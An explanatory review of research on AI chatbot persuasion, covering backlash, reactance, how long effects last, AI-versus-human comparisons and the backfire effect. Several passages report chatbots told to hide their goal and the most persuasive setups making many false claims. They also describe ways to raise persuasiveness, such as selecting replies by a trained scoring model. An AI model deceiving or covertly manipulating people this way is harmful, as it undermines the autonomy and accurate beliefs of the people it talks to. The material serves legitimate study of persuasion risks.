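# Backlash and psychological reactance as limits on mass AI persuasion

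## What could limit persuasion at scale

Mass persuasion is the attempt to change what large numbers of people think or do. Governments, parties and companies have long tried to do this with posters, broadcasts, advertisements and door-to-door canvassing, and some campaigns now use AI chatbots that argue with one person at a time. People often resist by ignoring the message, arguing back, losing trust in the source or turning against whoever sent it. In ordinary use, "backlash" covers all of these.

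In experiments that pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot, one conversation moves attitudes by around ten points on a scale from 0 to 100. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, compares this to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and coming out lukewarm about it. A million such conversations would move the average attitude of the roughly 260 million adults in the United States by 0.04 points, even if nobody took offence or forgot what they heard. Moving the average by one point would take 26 million conversations.

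A campaign can fall short because too few people listen or because the people it reaches push back. A sponsor can address the first problem by buying more advertising, or by buying an app that people already use. But if the campaign provokes anger, spending more may only make things worse, and the sponsor has to hide or soften the attempt to manipulate people.

AI can argue back and forth with people cheaply and quickly. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports computing costs of about five cents per conversation. In the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the AI systems wrote 294 words per reply with a delay of under a second, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Simon cites a large British experiment in which conversations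 were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than single static messages. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* describes an operation that published more articles on more topics once it had AI, and readers found them just as persuasive.

Getting people's attention has not become cheap in the same way. When Chen and colleagues advertised their chatbot on Meta's platforms without offering to pay participants, each conversation cost $3.68, of which $3.63 was spent on getting someone to start talking.

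### From a message to a lasting change

Chen and colleagues borrow a two-step account from the political scientist John Zaller, in which a voter must receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. For AI persuasion, it helps to divide the process into more steps. The message reaches a person, who then engages with it, which with a chatbot means replying at least once or twice. During the exchange, they may recognise that someone is trying to change their mind. They yield or resist, and if they yield, they later keep the new view or drift back to the old one.

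Put as a formula:

average shift in the target population = (share reached × share engaging × effect among the engaged × share of the effect that lasts) − (share put off × how far they move away)

Recognition acts only through the other factors, by reducing the effect or increasing the number of people put off.

Chen and colleagues supply numbers for nearly every term. Of 8,253 people who saw an advertisement offering a dollar for talking to the chatbot, 73 (0.9 percent) wrote at least two messages. In a survey experiment, such conversations raised support for in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants by 13 percentage points, and 5 of those points remained five weeks later. If the advertisement reached half of all American adults, the effect after five weeks would be 0.5 × 0.0088 × 13 × 0.38, or about 0.02 percentage points. This would mean 57,000 votes from 1.1 million conversations.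 That many votes in the right places could decide a close election, but they would not noticeably change national opinion.

That estimate assumes no backlash, which could matter a great deal when so few people engage. The average gain per person who saw the advertisement is only about 0.04 percentage points. If mild irritation moved the 99 percent who did not engage away by that much on average, the campaign would have achieved nothing, and no survey of ordinary size could detect so small a shift.

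The factors in this multiplication also depend on one another. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) summarises Zaller's model, in which people who pay little attention to politics rarely encounter political messages, while people who pay close attention know enough to resist the ones they dislike. Only those in between both receive and accept political messages. An effect that researchers measure on paid volunteers may therefore not carry over to people who answer an advertisement. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in their transcripts, where people from Prolific, a website that pays study participants, engaged more readily with the chatbot than people who came through Meta.

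Ben Tappin's essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that reach has more room to grow than persuasiveness. Some content reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content does, but hardly any message is tens or hundreds of times more persuasive than average. On a 100-point scale, a ten-point effect cannot grow a hundredfold. However, getting people to engage with a message is harder than showing it to them. The conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied lasted a median of 14 minutes, and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) says it is unclear how far people will sustain demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey. The effects can also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants five to ten months later, an initial shift of 12.9 points had shrunk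 to 1.9. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Brendan Nyhan and three co-authors expect that lasting change in mass opinion will generally remain difficult, even though AI makes political content easier to produce.

### Four outcomes that share one name

The mildest outcome that people call backlash is a smaller persuasive effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Participants who saw no notice moved 12.6 points toward the chatbot's side. Those who first read its instructions, including the instruction to conceal its goal, still moved 6.3 points toward it. A sponsor who meets only this kind of resistance can make up for it with twice as many conversations.

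An attempt at persuasion can also have no measurable effect, which is hard to interpret. People may have rejected the argument, some may have moved toward it while others moved away, or hardly anyone may have heard it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a chatbot that slipped arguments about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, into ordinary conversations. None of their seven weekly surveys detected a shift. But after five weeks, only a third of the participants assigned to this chatbot had come across the argument, so the lack of a detected shift shouldn't be read simply as resistance.

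Reversal, or backfire, means that people move away from the position a message argues for. By Guess and Coppock's definition, a message in favour of a policy backfires on a person if they would express a less favourable attitude after the message than they would without it. Nobody can observe both attitudes in one person, so researchers compare the average attitudes of groups that did and did not receive the message. A lower average in the group that received it shows that at least some people reversed, but a higher average does not rule out reversals. If ninety people move up by ten points and ten people move down by ten, the average still rises by eight. Researchers have observed reversals in some conditions. In *Confronting core issues*, they used the language model GPT-3 to write personalised arguments against people's most deeply held positions, and attitudes hardened only when the arguments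 were contentious and vitriolic.

People may drop a chatbot, block its sender or want the campaign fined, whether or not it changes their minds about the issue. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants who read the chatbot's instructions moved toward the campaign's policy but also supported stronger penalties against the campaign. In the study by Velez and colleagues, users of the stealth chatbot became less willing to keep using it or to recommend it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) treats avoidance of future campaigns and distrust of the sponsor as separate outcomes. Their effect comes later, when the next campaign reaches a smaller share of people, so experiments with a single conversation tend to miss it.

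### Where each limit acts

Three terms from psychology recur in this debate. Reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that feels threatened, and people express it by getting angry and arguing back. Persuasion knowledge is a person's awareness of when and how someone is trying to influence them. Inoculation, an idea from the social psychologist William McGuire, means exposing people to a weakened argument or a known trick, with a rebuttal, so that they resist the full version later.

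| Limit | Step where it acts | What it changes | Source of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and blocked accounts | Reaching | Share reached | Access |
| Indifference, competing demands on attention | Engaging | Share engaging | Lack of attention |
| Refusal to talk to a campaign or an AI | Engaging | Share engaging | Backlash |
| Persuasion knowledge, from a notice or the person's own suspicion | Recognising | Effect among the engaged | Backlash, often mild |
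| Reactance | Yielding or resisting | Effect among the engaged; possible reversal | Backlash |
| Inoculation | Yielding or resisting | Effect among the engaged | Learned resistance |
| Forgetting | Keeping or losing | Share of the effect that lasts | Neither |
| Anger at the sponsor, leaving the platform | After the exchange | Share reached next time | Backlash |
| Distrust of a whole channel | Engaging, yielding | Several factors at once | Backlash |

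Most experiments cover only part of this table. A study that pays people to talk to a chatbot fixes the share reached and the share engaging at 100% and measures what happens afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required everyone to complete two rounds of conversation, so the halved effect they found doesn't show how many people would have left after reading the notice. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch instead described an approach by a campaign and asked people whether they would take part, without holding any conversation.

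### Persuasion and manipulation

Simon describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as skipping that process by deceiving them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly treats manipulation as the kind of persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses "persuasion" as the umbrella term and "rational persuasion" as the opposite of manipulation, while other writers use "persuasion" only for the rational kind. These accounts share the idea that manipulation works by deceiving people or hiding its purpose.

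Borderline cases of manipulation are easy to find. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) examines two tests: whether the influence is hidden, and whether it bypasses reason. The second test covers a chatbot that guilt-trips someone into donating, but not peer pressure or charm. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) doubts that a clear line exists, and gives the selective use of facts as an example.

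The tests can give different results for the same chatbot, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment shows. Their chatbot was told to persuade with facts and evidence, which appeals to reason, and to keep its goal secret, which makes the influence hidden. When people could see these instructions, the influence was no longer hidden and the chatbot lost half its effect. Limits that depend on recognition therefore constrain manipulators most, because they need their targets not to notice. Lack of attention doesn't provide the same protection, because it limits an honest vaccination campaign as much as a foreign propagandist.

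### Units of measurement

The simplest unit for measuring persuasion is a point on a 0 to 100 scale. Someone who rates a policy at 45 before a conversation and 55 after it has moved ten points. An average shift of ten points can also mean that one person in five moved fifty points and the rest did not move.

A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, and researchers can use it to compare studies with different scales. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report that reading the instructions cut persuasion by 6.77 points, or 0.25 SD, so one SD in their data is about 27 points. This conversion applies only within that study.

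Percentage points usually measure a change in the share of people who hold a view. If support for a policy rises from 40 to 45 percent of voters, it has risen by five percentage points. Reporting a shift in attitudes this way can make it look much larger. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. When they sorted answers into votes for and against a basic income, the same conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points, presumably because many participants were close to the dividing line. Hackenburg and colleagues also use "percentage points" for shifts on their 0 to 100 attitude scale, where the figure is not a share of people.

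Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and the listener's sense that the persuader had made things up (r = 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1). The two had only a quarter of one percent of their variation in common (r²), so listeners were barely able to detect falsehood.

An intention-to-treat effect averages over everyone assigned to receive a message, including those who never got it. For Velez and colleagues' stealth chatbot, this effect was 0.034 SD. Assignment raised the share of people who received at least one of the intended arguments by 51 percentage points, and dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of roughly 0.07 SD among the people the argument reached. A sponsor has more reason to care about the 0.034 figure because it also pays for attempts to reach people who never receive the argument.

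## How far AI moves people who listen

How much backlash matters depends on how far a chatbot can move the people who listen to it. The first studies suggested that AI persuades about as well as humans do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an AI advantage of 0.02 SD, too small to distinguish from zero. Its search ended in May 2025. Seven of its twelve comparisons tested a single written message, and five of those seven used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by then. Results also varied between studies by much more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular chatbot.

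Later experiments used newer models that could respond to participants' arguments. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging two to ten rounds of messages with a model instructed to argue for one side. Averaged across versions of the chatbot, their ratings moved 9.4 points further than those of a control group that had no such conversation.

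A 200-word text by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5 the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. A static message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive exchanges over a generic message, but its two American studies were much smaller and could more easily have missed a difference of three points.

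### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The British experiments varied the model's size, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the user. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training was associated with a 1.6-point increase in persuasion, less than the 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o that were probably equal in size. The likely cause of that difference is post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from large amounts of text.

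The researchers also tried their own post-training, using 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how far each reply would shift the user's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point shift that freely available models achieved without it, but only about 0.6 points for commercial models. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a sponsor doesn't need the cooperation of a large AI company.

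Of eight sets of instructions given to the model, the one to supply facts and evidence worked best. It produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than that simple instruction, as did deep canvassing, which human campaigners use to get people talking about their own experiences.

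Personalisation added 0.4 points to a baseline of 8.5, even when the researchers trained models on participants' age, party, ideology and stated reasons. A campaign could therefore use the same chatbot for everyone with little loss of persuasive effect, and without the personal data whose use might alarm people.

The successful versions made more checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. But accuracy fell as persuasion rose. The newer GPT-4o got 62 percent of its claims right when its instructions called for facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people by an estimated 15.9 points and produced 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30 percent were inaccurate. In the average condition, the chatbot made 5.6 claims per conversation, of which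 16 percent were inaccurate.

The falsehoods seem to be a by-product. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. A sponsor could therefore mislead many people without intending to lie, by choosing the most persuasive version of the chatbot.

### Voters and candidates

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether chatbots could also shift support for candidates. In experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, a chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates. Its instructions were to be positive, respectful and focused on facts, according to Scimex (*Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*).

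In the American experiment, over 2,000 people talked with the chatbot for about six minutes. The version that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, put this at roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by around ten points, according to Particle News' *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads*.

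One plausible reason for the gap is that Americans already knew a lot about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* cites earlier research in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less well. If this is right, chatbots have the most influence in elections that get little coverage, but campaigns in those elections also have to work harder to get anyone to talk to one.

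Arguments about policy were again more persuasive than arguments about personality, and accuracy was again a problem. In all three countries, the models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims (Nature Asia, 2025).

### Chatbots against skilled humans

These results don't show that AI has an advantage over a good human campaigner. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether it does in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. Their human persuaders included randomly chosen crowd workers, the top 87 of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The researchers also hired professional canvassers who had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

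| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. They then made about 50% more claims per conversation, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

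When the researchers had the AI write about as much as a debater, some 50 words per message, and wait around a minute and a half before replying, its advantage over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points. The number of checkable claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. The AI therefore seems to win by making more claims, and a chatbot limited to short text messages would presumably lose part of its lead.

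*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments on immigration and the minimum wage, which tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 Americans. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people on its side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Instructions to use facts and evidence did not make every model more persuasive. They raised Claude's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others.

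These results don't necessarily conflict, since a model can make many claims without citing sources. The experiment that slowed the AI down is the better evidence that volume matters, because participants were randomly assigned to the slow version. But it changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it can't separate their effects.

Chen, Kalla and Le also compared chatbots with a real form of campaigning, a 30-to-60-second video in which an advocate argued for in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while the chatbots averaged 20.3. In 2025, they and three colleagues had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. The chatbots' lead per person is real but modest, and a video requires much less of its audience.

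Hackenburg and colleagues also measured donations, because people can change a survey answer without giving anything up. Participants talked with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The sums were small and came from the researchers, but participants were giving up money they could have kept. The AI's lead over the canvassers was proportionally larger for donations than for attitudes.

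### Resistance inside the conversation

If reactance limited AI persuasion to small effects, it should appear first among people who disagree with the chatbot, since they have the most reason to feel pressured. Their views should shift less than other people's, or shift away from the chatbot's position. Stronger attempts to persuade should also change views less than milder ones.

People who initially disagreed moved more than participants overall. Among those who began by opposing the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with the various groups of humans. In the 2025 British experiments, the average chatbot moved initial opponents by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 points for all participants, and the most persuasive combination moved opponents by an estimated 26.1 points.

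Starting position explains part of this. Someone who starts at 20 on a 100-point scale has more room to move up than someone who starts at 80, and some people who give a low answer the first time will drift back toward the middle without any persuasion. But both effects apply equally to opponents who talked with a human, because participants were randomly assigned to the AI or a human. So neither effect can explain why the AI converted so many more opponents.

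The 48 percent counts a person who goes from 45 to 55 as converted but not one who goes from 5 to 40, so it does not show how many opponents changed their views dramatically. The average could also hide people whose views hardened.

Making more claims also increased persuasion, at least within the range the researchers tested. The AI at full speed made three times as many claims as the slow version and was 4.2 points more persuasive. Each additional claim added less as the number grew, which looks more like saturation than backlash.

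Participants could end the conversation after their second message, yet they exchanged an average of 6.5 rounds with the AI and 4.7 with the coached debaters. Conversations with the slowed-down AI averaged 6.4 rounds, so fast replies don't explain the difference. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the professional canvassers.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking with a human or an AI, so people who would have resisted an AI may not have known they were talking with one. The voter experiments partly fill this gap in the evidence. Participants knew that an AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia notes, and their views still shifted.

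There are signs of milder resistance. Chen, Kalla and Le used a language model to rate the chatbots' tactics in 4,790 conversations, and found that the more a chatbot challenged or rebutted the user, the less it persuaded them. Confrontation could be provoking people, but it could just as well be that chatbots argue more with people who aren't budging. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

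DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) provide firmer evidence in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT for three rounds about an economic misconception they held. Participants who first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their side changed their minds less than those who didn't read it. Disclosing a chatbot's hidden instructions had a similar effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. So people can discount what a chatbot tells them when someone gives them a reason to, but without one, most of those who stay in the conversation don't seem to resist much.

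### How much of the effect lasts

About 40 percent of AI's persuasive effect remains after a month. In the British experiments of 2025, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained, and Chen and colleagues found a similar share in their tuition experiment. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained, according to the peer review file for their paper, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*.

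The decay then seems to slow. If the effect kept shrinking by 60 percent a month, only 1 percent would remain after five months, but Hackenburg and colleagues still found 14 percent after five to ten months. The effect of their human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The studies differ too much to give an exact curve, but together they suggest that most of a conversation's effect fades quickly and a small part lasts.

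The small effect that remained after ten months helps rule out the possibility that the immediate effects came only from participants telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since they would have little reason to keep doing so that long. It also counts against a delayed backlash, in which people come to resent the conversation and overcorrect. On average, participants returned almost to their old views but did not move past them.

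When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, however, neither the AI's earlier appeal nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

### Paid, one-sided and brief

All these experiments recruited people who had agreed to take a survey, usually for money. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, paid about £12 an hour. Pay does not fully explain why people kept talking, because participants in the British experiments of 2025 stayed for seven rounds of conversation on average when two would have earned them the same fee. But they had already agreed to answer questions about politics, which most people targeted by a campaign never do.

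Participants also heard only one side. In an election, a voter who talks with one party's chatbot may see the other party's advertisements an hour later or mention the conversation to a sceptical friend. None of the experiments measured how much of a ten-point shift would remain afterwards. If both sides used equally good chatbots and reached the same people, much of the effect might cancel out even if nobody resisted being persuaded.

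Most participants had one conversation about a given issue. To make up for fading effects, a sponsor has to try again, and it isn't clear that the second or tenth attempt works as well as the first. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues can't settle this, because so many participants never came across the argument.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) look more closely at repetition in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Participants answered ten quiz questions and earned money for each correct answer, while a chat partner argued for one of two options. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned a bonus for persuading them, and argued for the wrong answer on about half the questions. Participants knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

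Overall, participants chose the option Claude argued for 67.5 percent of the time, and the option a human argued for 59.9 percent of the time. But Claude's lead was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by roughly one point with each further question, while the humans stayed equally persuasive throughout. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. A second model, DeepSeek v3, became less persuasive in the same way.

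Participants seem to have learned from recognizing when the AI was wrong. After they had remained at least 80 percent confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, the rate at which they followed it fell from 72.6 to 60.5 percent. Recognizing that a human was wrong made almost no difference (60.0 to 59.1 percent). Claude lost its advantage over humans but kept a good deal of influence, since participants still followed it about as often as they followed a human.

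This kind of learning may be harder in politics. Someone who is sure of a quiz answer can tell when the chatbot is wrong, and loses money by trusting it anyway. Participants in the political experiments could barely tell which persuaders were making false claims, and being misled had no consequences they would notice.

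## Reactance: how it works and how large it is

Psychologists have studied reactance since 1966, when Jack Brehm proposed that people resist when someone seems to be taking away a choice, sometimes even one they had little wish to make. If reactance is strong enough, a campaign that presses harder will achieve less, and at some point it will move people toward the opposite view.

### From a threatened freedom to resistance

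*Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) sets out Brehm's theory in four steps. First, a person has a freedom to do something or hold an opinion. They have to know about the freedom and feel able to use it, so a message can't provoke reactance about a choice they never thought was theirs. Second, something threatens the freedom. A ban removes it outright, while an attempt at persuasion only makes it harder to use. Third, the threat arouses reactance, which motivates the person to get the freedom back. Fourth, they try to do so.

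Political arguments can threaten a freedom without forbidding anything. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists the freedoms at stake: to hold a particular view, to change it, and to avoid taking a position. A chatbot that presses an undecided voter to choose a candidate threatens the freedom to stay undecided, even if the voter has nothing against the candidate.

The most direct way to restore a freedom is to do the opposite of what the message asks, which researchers call a boomerang effect. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of underage American college students who drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21. People can also restore a freedom indirectly. In *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, Reynolds-Tylus (2019) describes how someone annoyed by a warning about binge drinking might come to like binge drinking more, seek the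 company of binge drinkers, criticize the source of the warning or deny that there is a problem. A political campaign could therefore lose goodwill through reactance without changing anyone's view of its policy.

Reactance should be stronger when the threatened freedom matters more to the person and when the threat is more severe. It also tends to grow when people notice that a message is meant to persuade them. Brehm and a co-author later suggested that it rises with the share of a person's freedoms that is threatened, but few studies have tested this, and their results conflict.

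Forceful wording is the best-studied cause of reactance. Researchers typically compare messages full of words like "must" and "should" with messages that say "perhaps" or "maybe". In a 1991 experiment that Rosenberg and colleagues describe, college students who received forceful warnings about alcohol drank more than those who received mild ones.

Some people are more prone to reactance than others. In one study, a message that called COVID-19 vaccination mandatory produced more reactance than one that called it voluntary, but only among people with a stronger general tendency to feel that others are limiting their freedom. Confidence also matters. People who felt safe and certain reacted most strongly to a controlling message, while people who felt uncertain reacted about equally to controlling and supportive ones. If the same holds in politics, committed partisans should show the most reactance,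 and undecided voters, whom campaigns most want to reach, should show less.

### Anger and arguing back

For decades nobody measured reactance directly. Brehm thought it couldn't be done, so researchers inferred reactance from its supposed effects, such as people disliking a message's source or doing the opposite of what the message recommended. This made the theory hard to test because, as Reynolds-Tylus explains, it was too easy to blame reactance after the fact whenever a message failed.

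In 2005 the communication researchers Dillard and Shen compared four accounts of reactance. It might be only silent arguing against the message, only anger, both with separate effects on persuasion, or both so intertwined that their effects can't be separated. Dillard and Shen gave people more and less forceful messages about flossing and student drinking. The last account fitted the responses best, with anger and negative thoughts contributing about equally.

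The standard method for measuring reactance covers both anger and negative thoughts. For anger, researchers ask people how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message made them feel, each on a scale from 0 to 4. For negative thoughts, they ask people to write down whatever went through their minds as they read. Coders split these notes into single thoughts, discard feelings and anything irrelevant, and count the thoughts that oppose the message.

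People can also get angry at a message because of its grammar rather than because it threatens their freedom. Researchers therefore measure the sense of threat separately, using statements such as "The message tried to make a decision for me". They then test whether it leads to the anger and negative thoughts. Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025), in *Pushing Reactance Theory*, tested this two-step process in a web experiment with 955 people and found that it fitted the data better than the alternatives.

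A high score on this measure shows that a message annoyed someone, but not that it made them feel less free. *The Intertwined Model of Reactance for Resistance and Persuasive Boomerang* reports that poor arguments and personal insults produce the same mixture of anger and negative thoughts. The cause of the annoyance matters to a campaign because softer wording won't fix a bad argument.

### The size of the effect

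A 2013 meta-analysis by Rains combined 20 studies with 4,942 participants. According to Reynolds-Tylus, it supported the intertwined model and confirmed that forceful wording increases both reactance and the sense of threat.

Li and Shi (2025), in *Message effects on psychological reactance*, extended the evidence to 2024, with 33 studies and 146 effect sizes. They report these correlations:

| Relationship | Correlation |
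|---|---|
| Forceful wording and reactance overall | .20 |
| Forceful wording and anger | .21 |
| Forceful wording and negative thoughts | .17 |
| Anger and persuasion | −.23 |
| Negative thoughts and persuasion | −.18 |

A correlation of .20 means that people who read a forceful message scored about 0.4 SD higher on reactance than people who read a mild one. Whether a message stressed the benefits of acting or the harms of not acting made no significant difference.

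Hong Kong Baptist University's *Ditch the directives*, a summary of the same research, also reports that text provoked more reactance than video, and that messages about habitual behaviour provoked more than others. Chatbots mostly argue in text, so they may provoke more reactance than video would. But a view on immigration policy is not a habit like smoking, so political messages may provoke less reactance than health messages do.

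*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 health studies with 10,658 participants and reached broadly similar conclusions, although results varied widely between studies. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the pooled analysis found only a weak negative link between reactance and persuasion. Messages with more forceful features did not provoke stronger reactions.

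Li and Shi's correlations allow a rough estimate of how much persuasion a forceful message loses. If the wording affects persuasion only by making people angry, the two correlations multiply:

0.21 × (−0.23) ≈ −0.05

For two groups of equal size, a small correlation is about half the difference between them in standard deviations, so the −0.05 for anger corresponds to roughly −0.10 SD. The same calculation for negative thoughts gives −0.03, or about −0.06 SD. Anger and negative thoughts overlap, so adding the two to get −0.16 SD would count some of the resistance twice.

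The openly persuasive AI conversation in the experiment by Velez and colleagues moved attitudes by 0.36 SD. On these numbers, forceful wording would reduce such an effect by a quarter to a little under half.

This comparison is only a rough guide. Researchers could randomly assign the wording but not the anger. People who already disliked a recommendation were probably both angrier and harder to persuade, in which case the correlation overstates anger's effect. The estimate also compares forceful messages with mild ones, whereas 0.36 SD is the total effect of a conversation, already reduced by any reactance it provoked. Subtracting the estimate from that figure would count the reactance twice. Much of the reactance research also uses short health messages, which, unlike a chatbot, can't answer a reader's objections.

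Forceful wording may also have benefits that offset the anger. In Bernard's thesis experiment with 396 people (*Examining the Use of Alternative Restoration Scripts on the Psychological Reactance Process*), forceful messages about exercise and nutrition provoked reactance but still produced more positive attitudes than milder ones. One thesis can't establish that this is common, but it shows why more anger need not mean less persuasion overall.

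Hong Kong Baptist University's summary overstates the data when it says that forceful language drives audiences to do the exact opposite of what a message requests. Anger and persuasion can be negatively correlated even if nobody moves away from the message's position. For example, a message might move calm readers ten points toward its position and angry readers only five.

### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

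The idea that persuasion can backfire is older than reactance theory. Guess and Coppock trace it to a 1944 study of voters by Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues, who noticed "several boomerangs" among people who resented what they had read or heard. Lazarsfeld's team thought personal contact was less likely than the media to cause boomerangs. If a conversation with a chatbot resembles personal contact in this respect, it should backfire less often than an advertisement.

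A famous 1979 experiment by the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper seemed to show reversal in the laboratory. They gave students mixed evidence about whether the death penalty deters crime. Afterward, both supporters and opponents of the death penalty said they held their original view more strongly.

In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler popularised the term "backfire effect". They had shown people mock news articles, some with a correction of a misleading claim. Poynter (2016) reports that conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them. The research took place in 2005 and 2006, when the Iraq War was constantly in the news. Graph Paper Diaries' *5 Things You Should Know About the “Backfire Effect”* describes an early sample of about 130 college students, a quarter of them conservative.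 That is only about thirty conservatives, not all of whom would have seen the correction.

Research on vaccines then seemed to confirm the danger. In 2014, Nyhan and colleagues found that correcting a misperception about vaccines made people already wary of them less willing to get vaccinated. Nyhan and Reifler replicated this in 2015.

Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, ran a far larger test. In five experiments with more than 10,100 participants, they tested whether correcting misleading claims by politicians from both main American parties changed people's beliefs. In an early draft that covered 36 issues, the only correction that backfired was about weapons in Iraq, as in Nyhan and Reifler's work. Wood and Porter also tried a simpler phrasing of that correction. Their final paper covers 52 issues and reports no correction that could trigger a backfire.

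Ideology made only a small difference to how often corrections worked. Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85 percent of issues among liberals, 96 percent among moderates and 83 percent among conservatives. The Logic of Science's *Is the “backfire effect” real?* (2026) lists more than a dozen studies that together show no consistent backfire, several co-authored by the people who first reported the effect.

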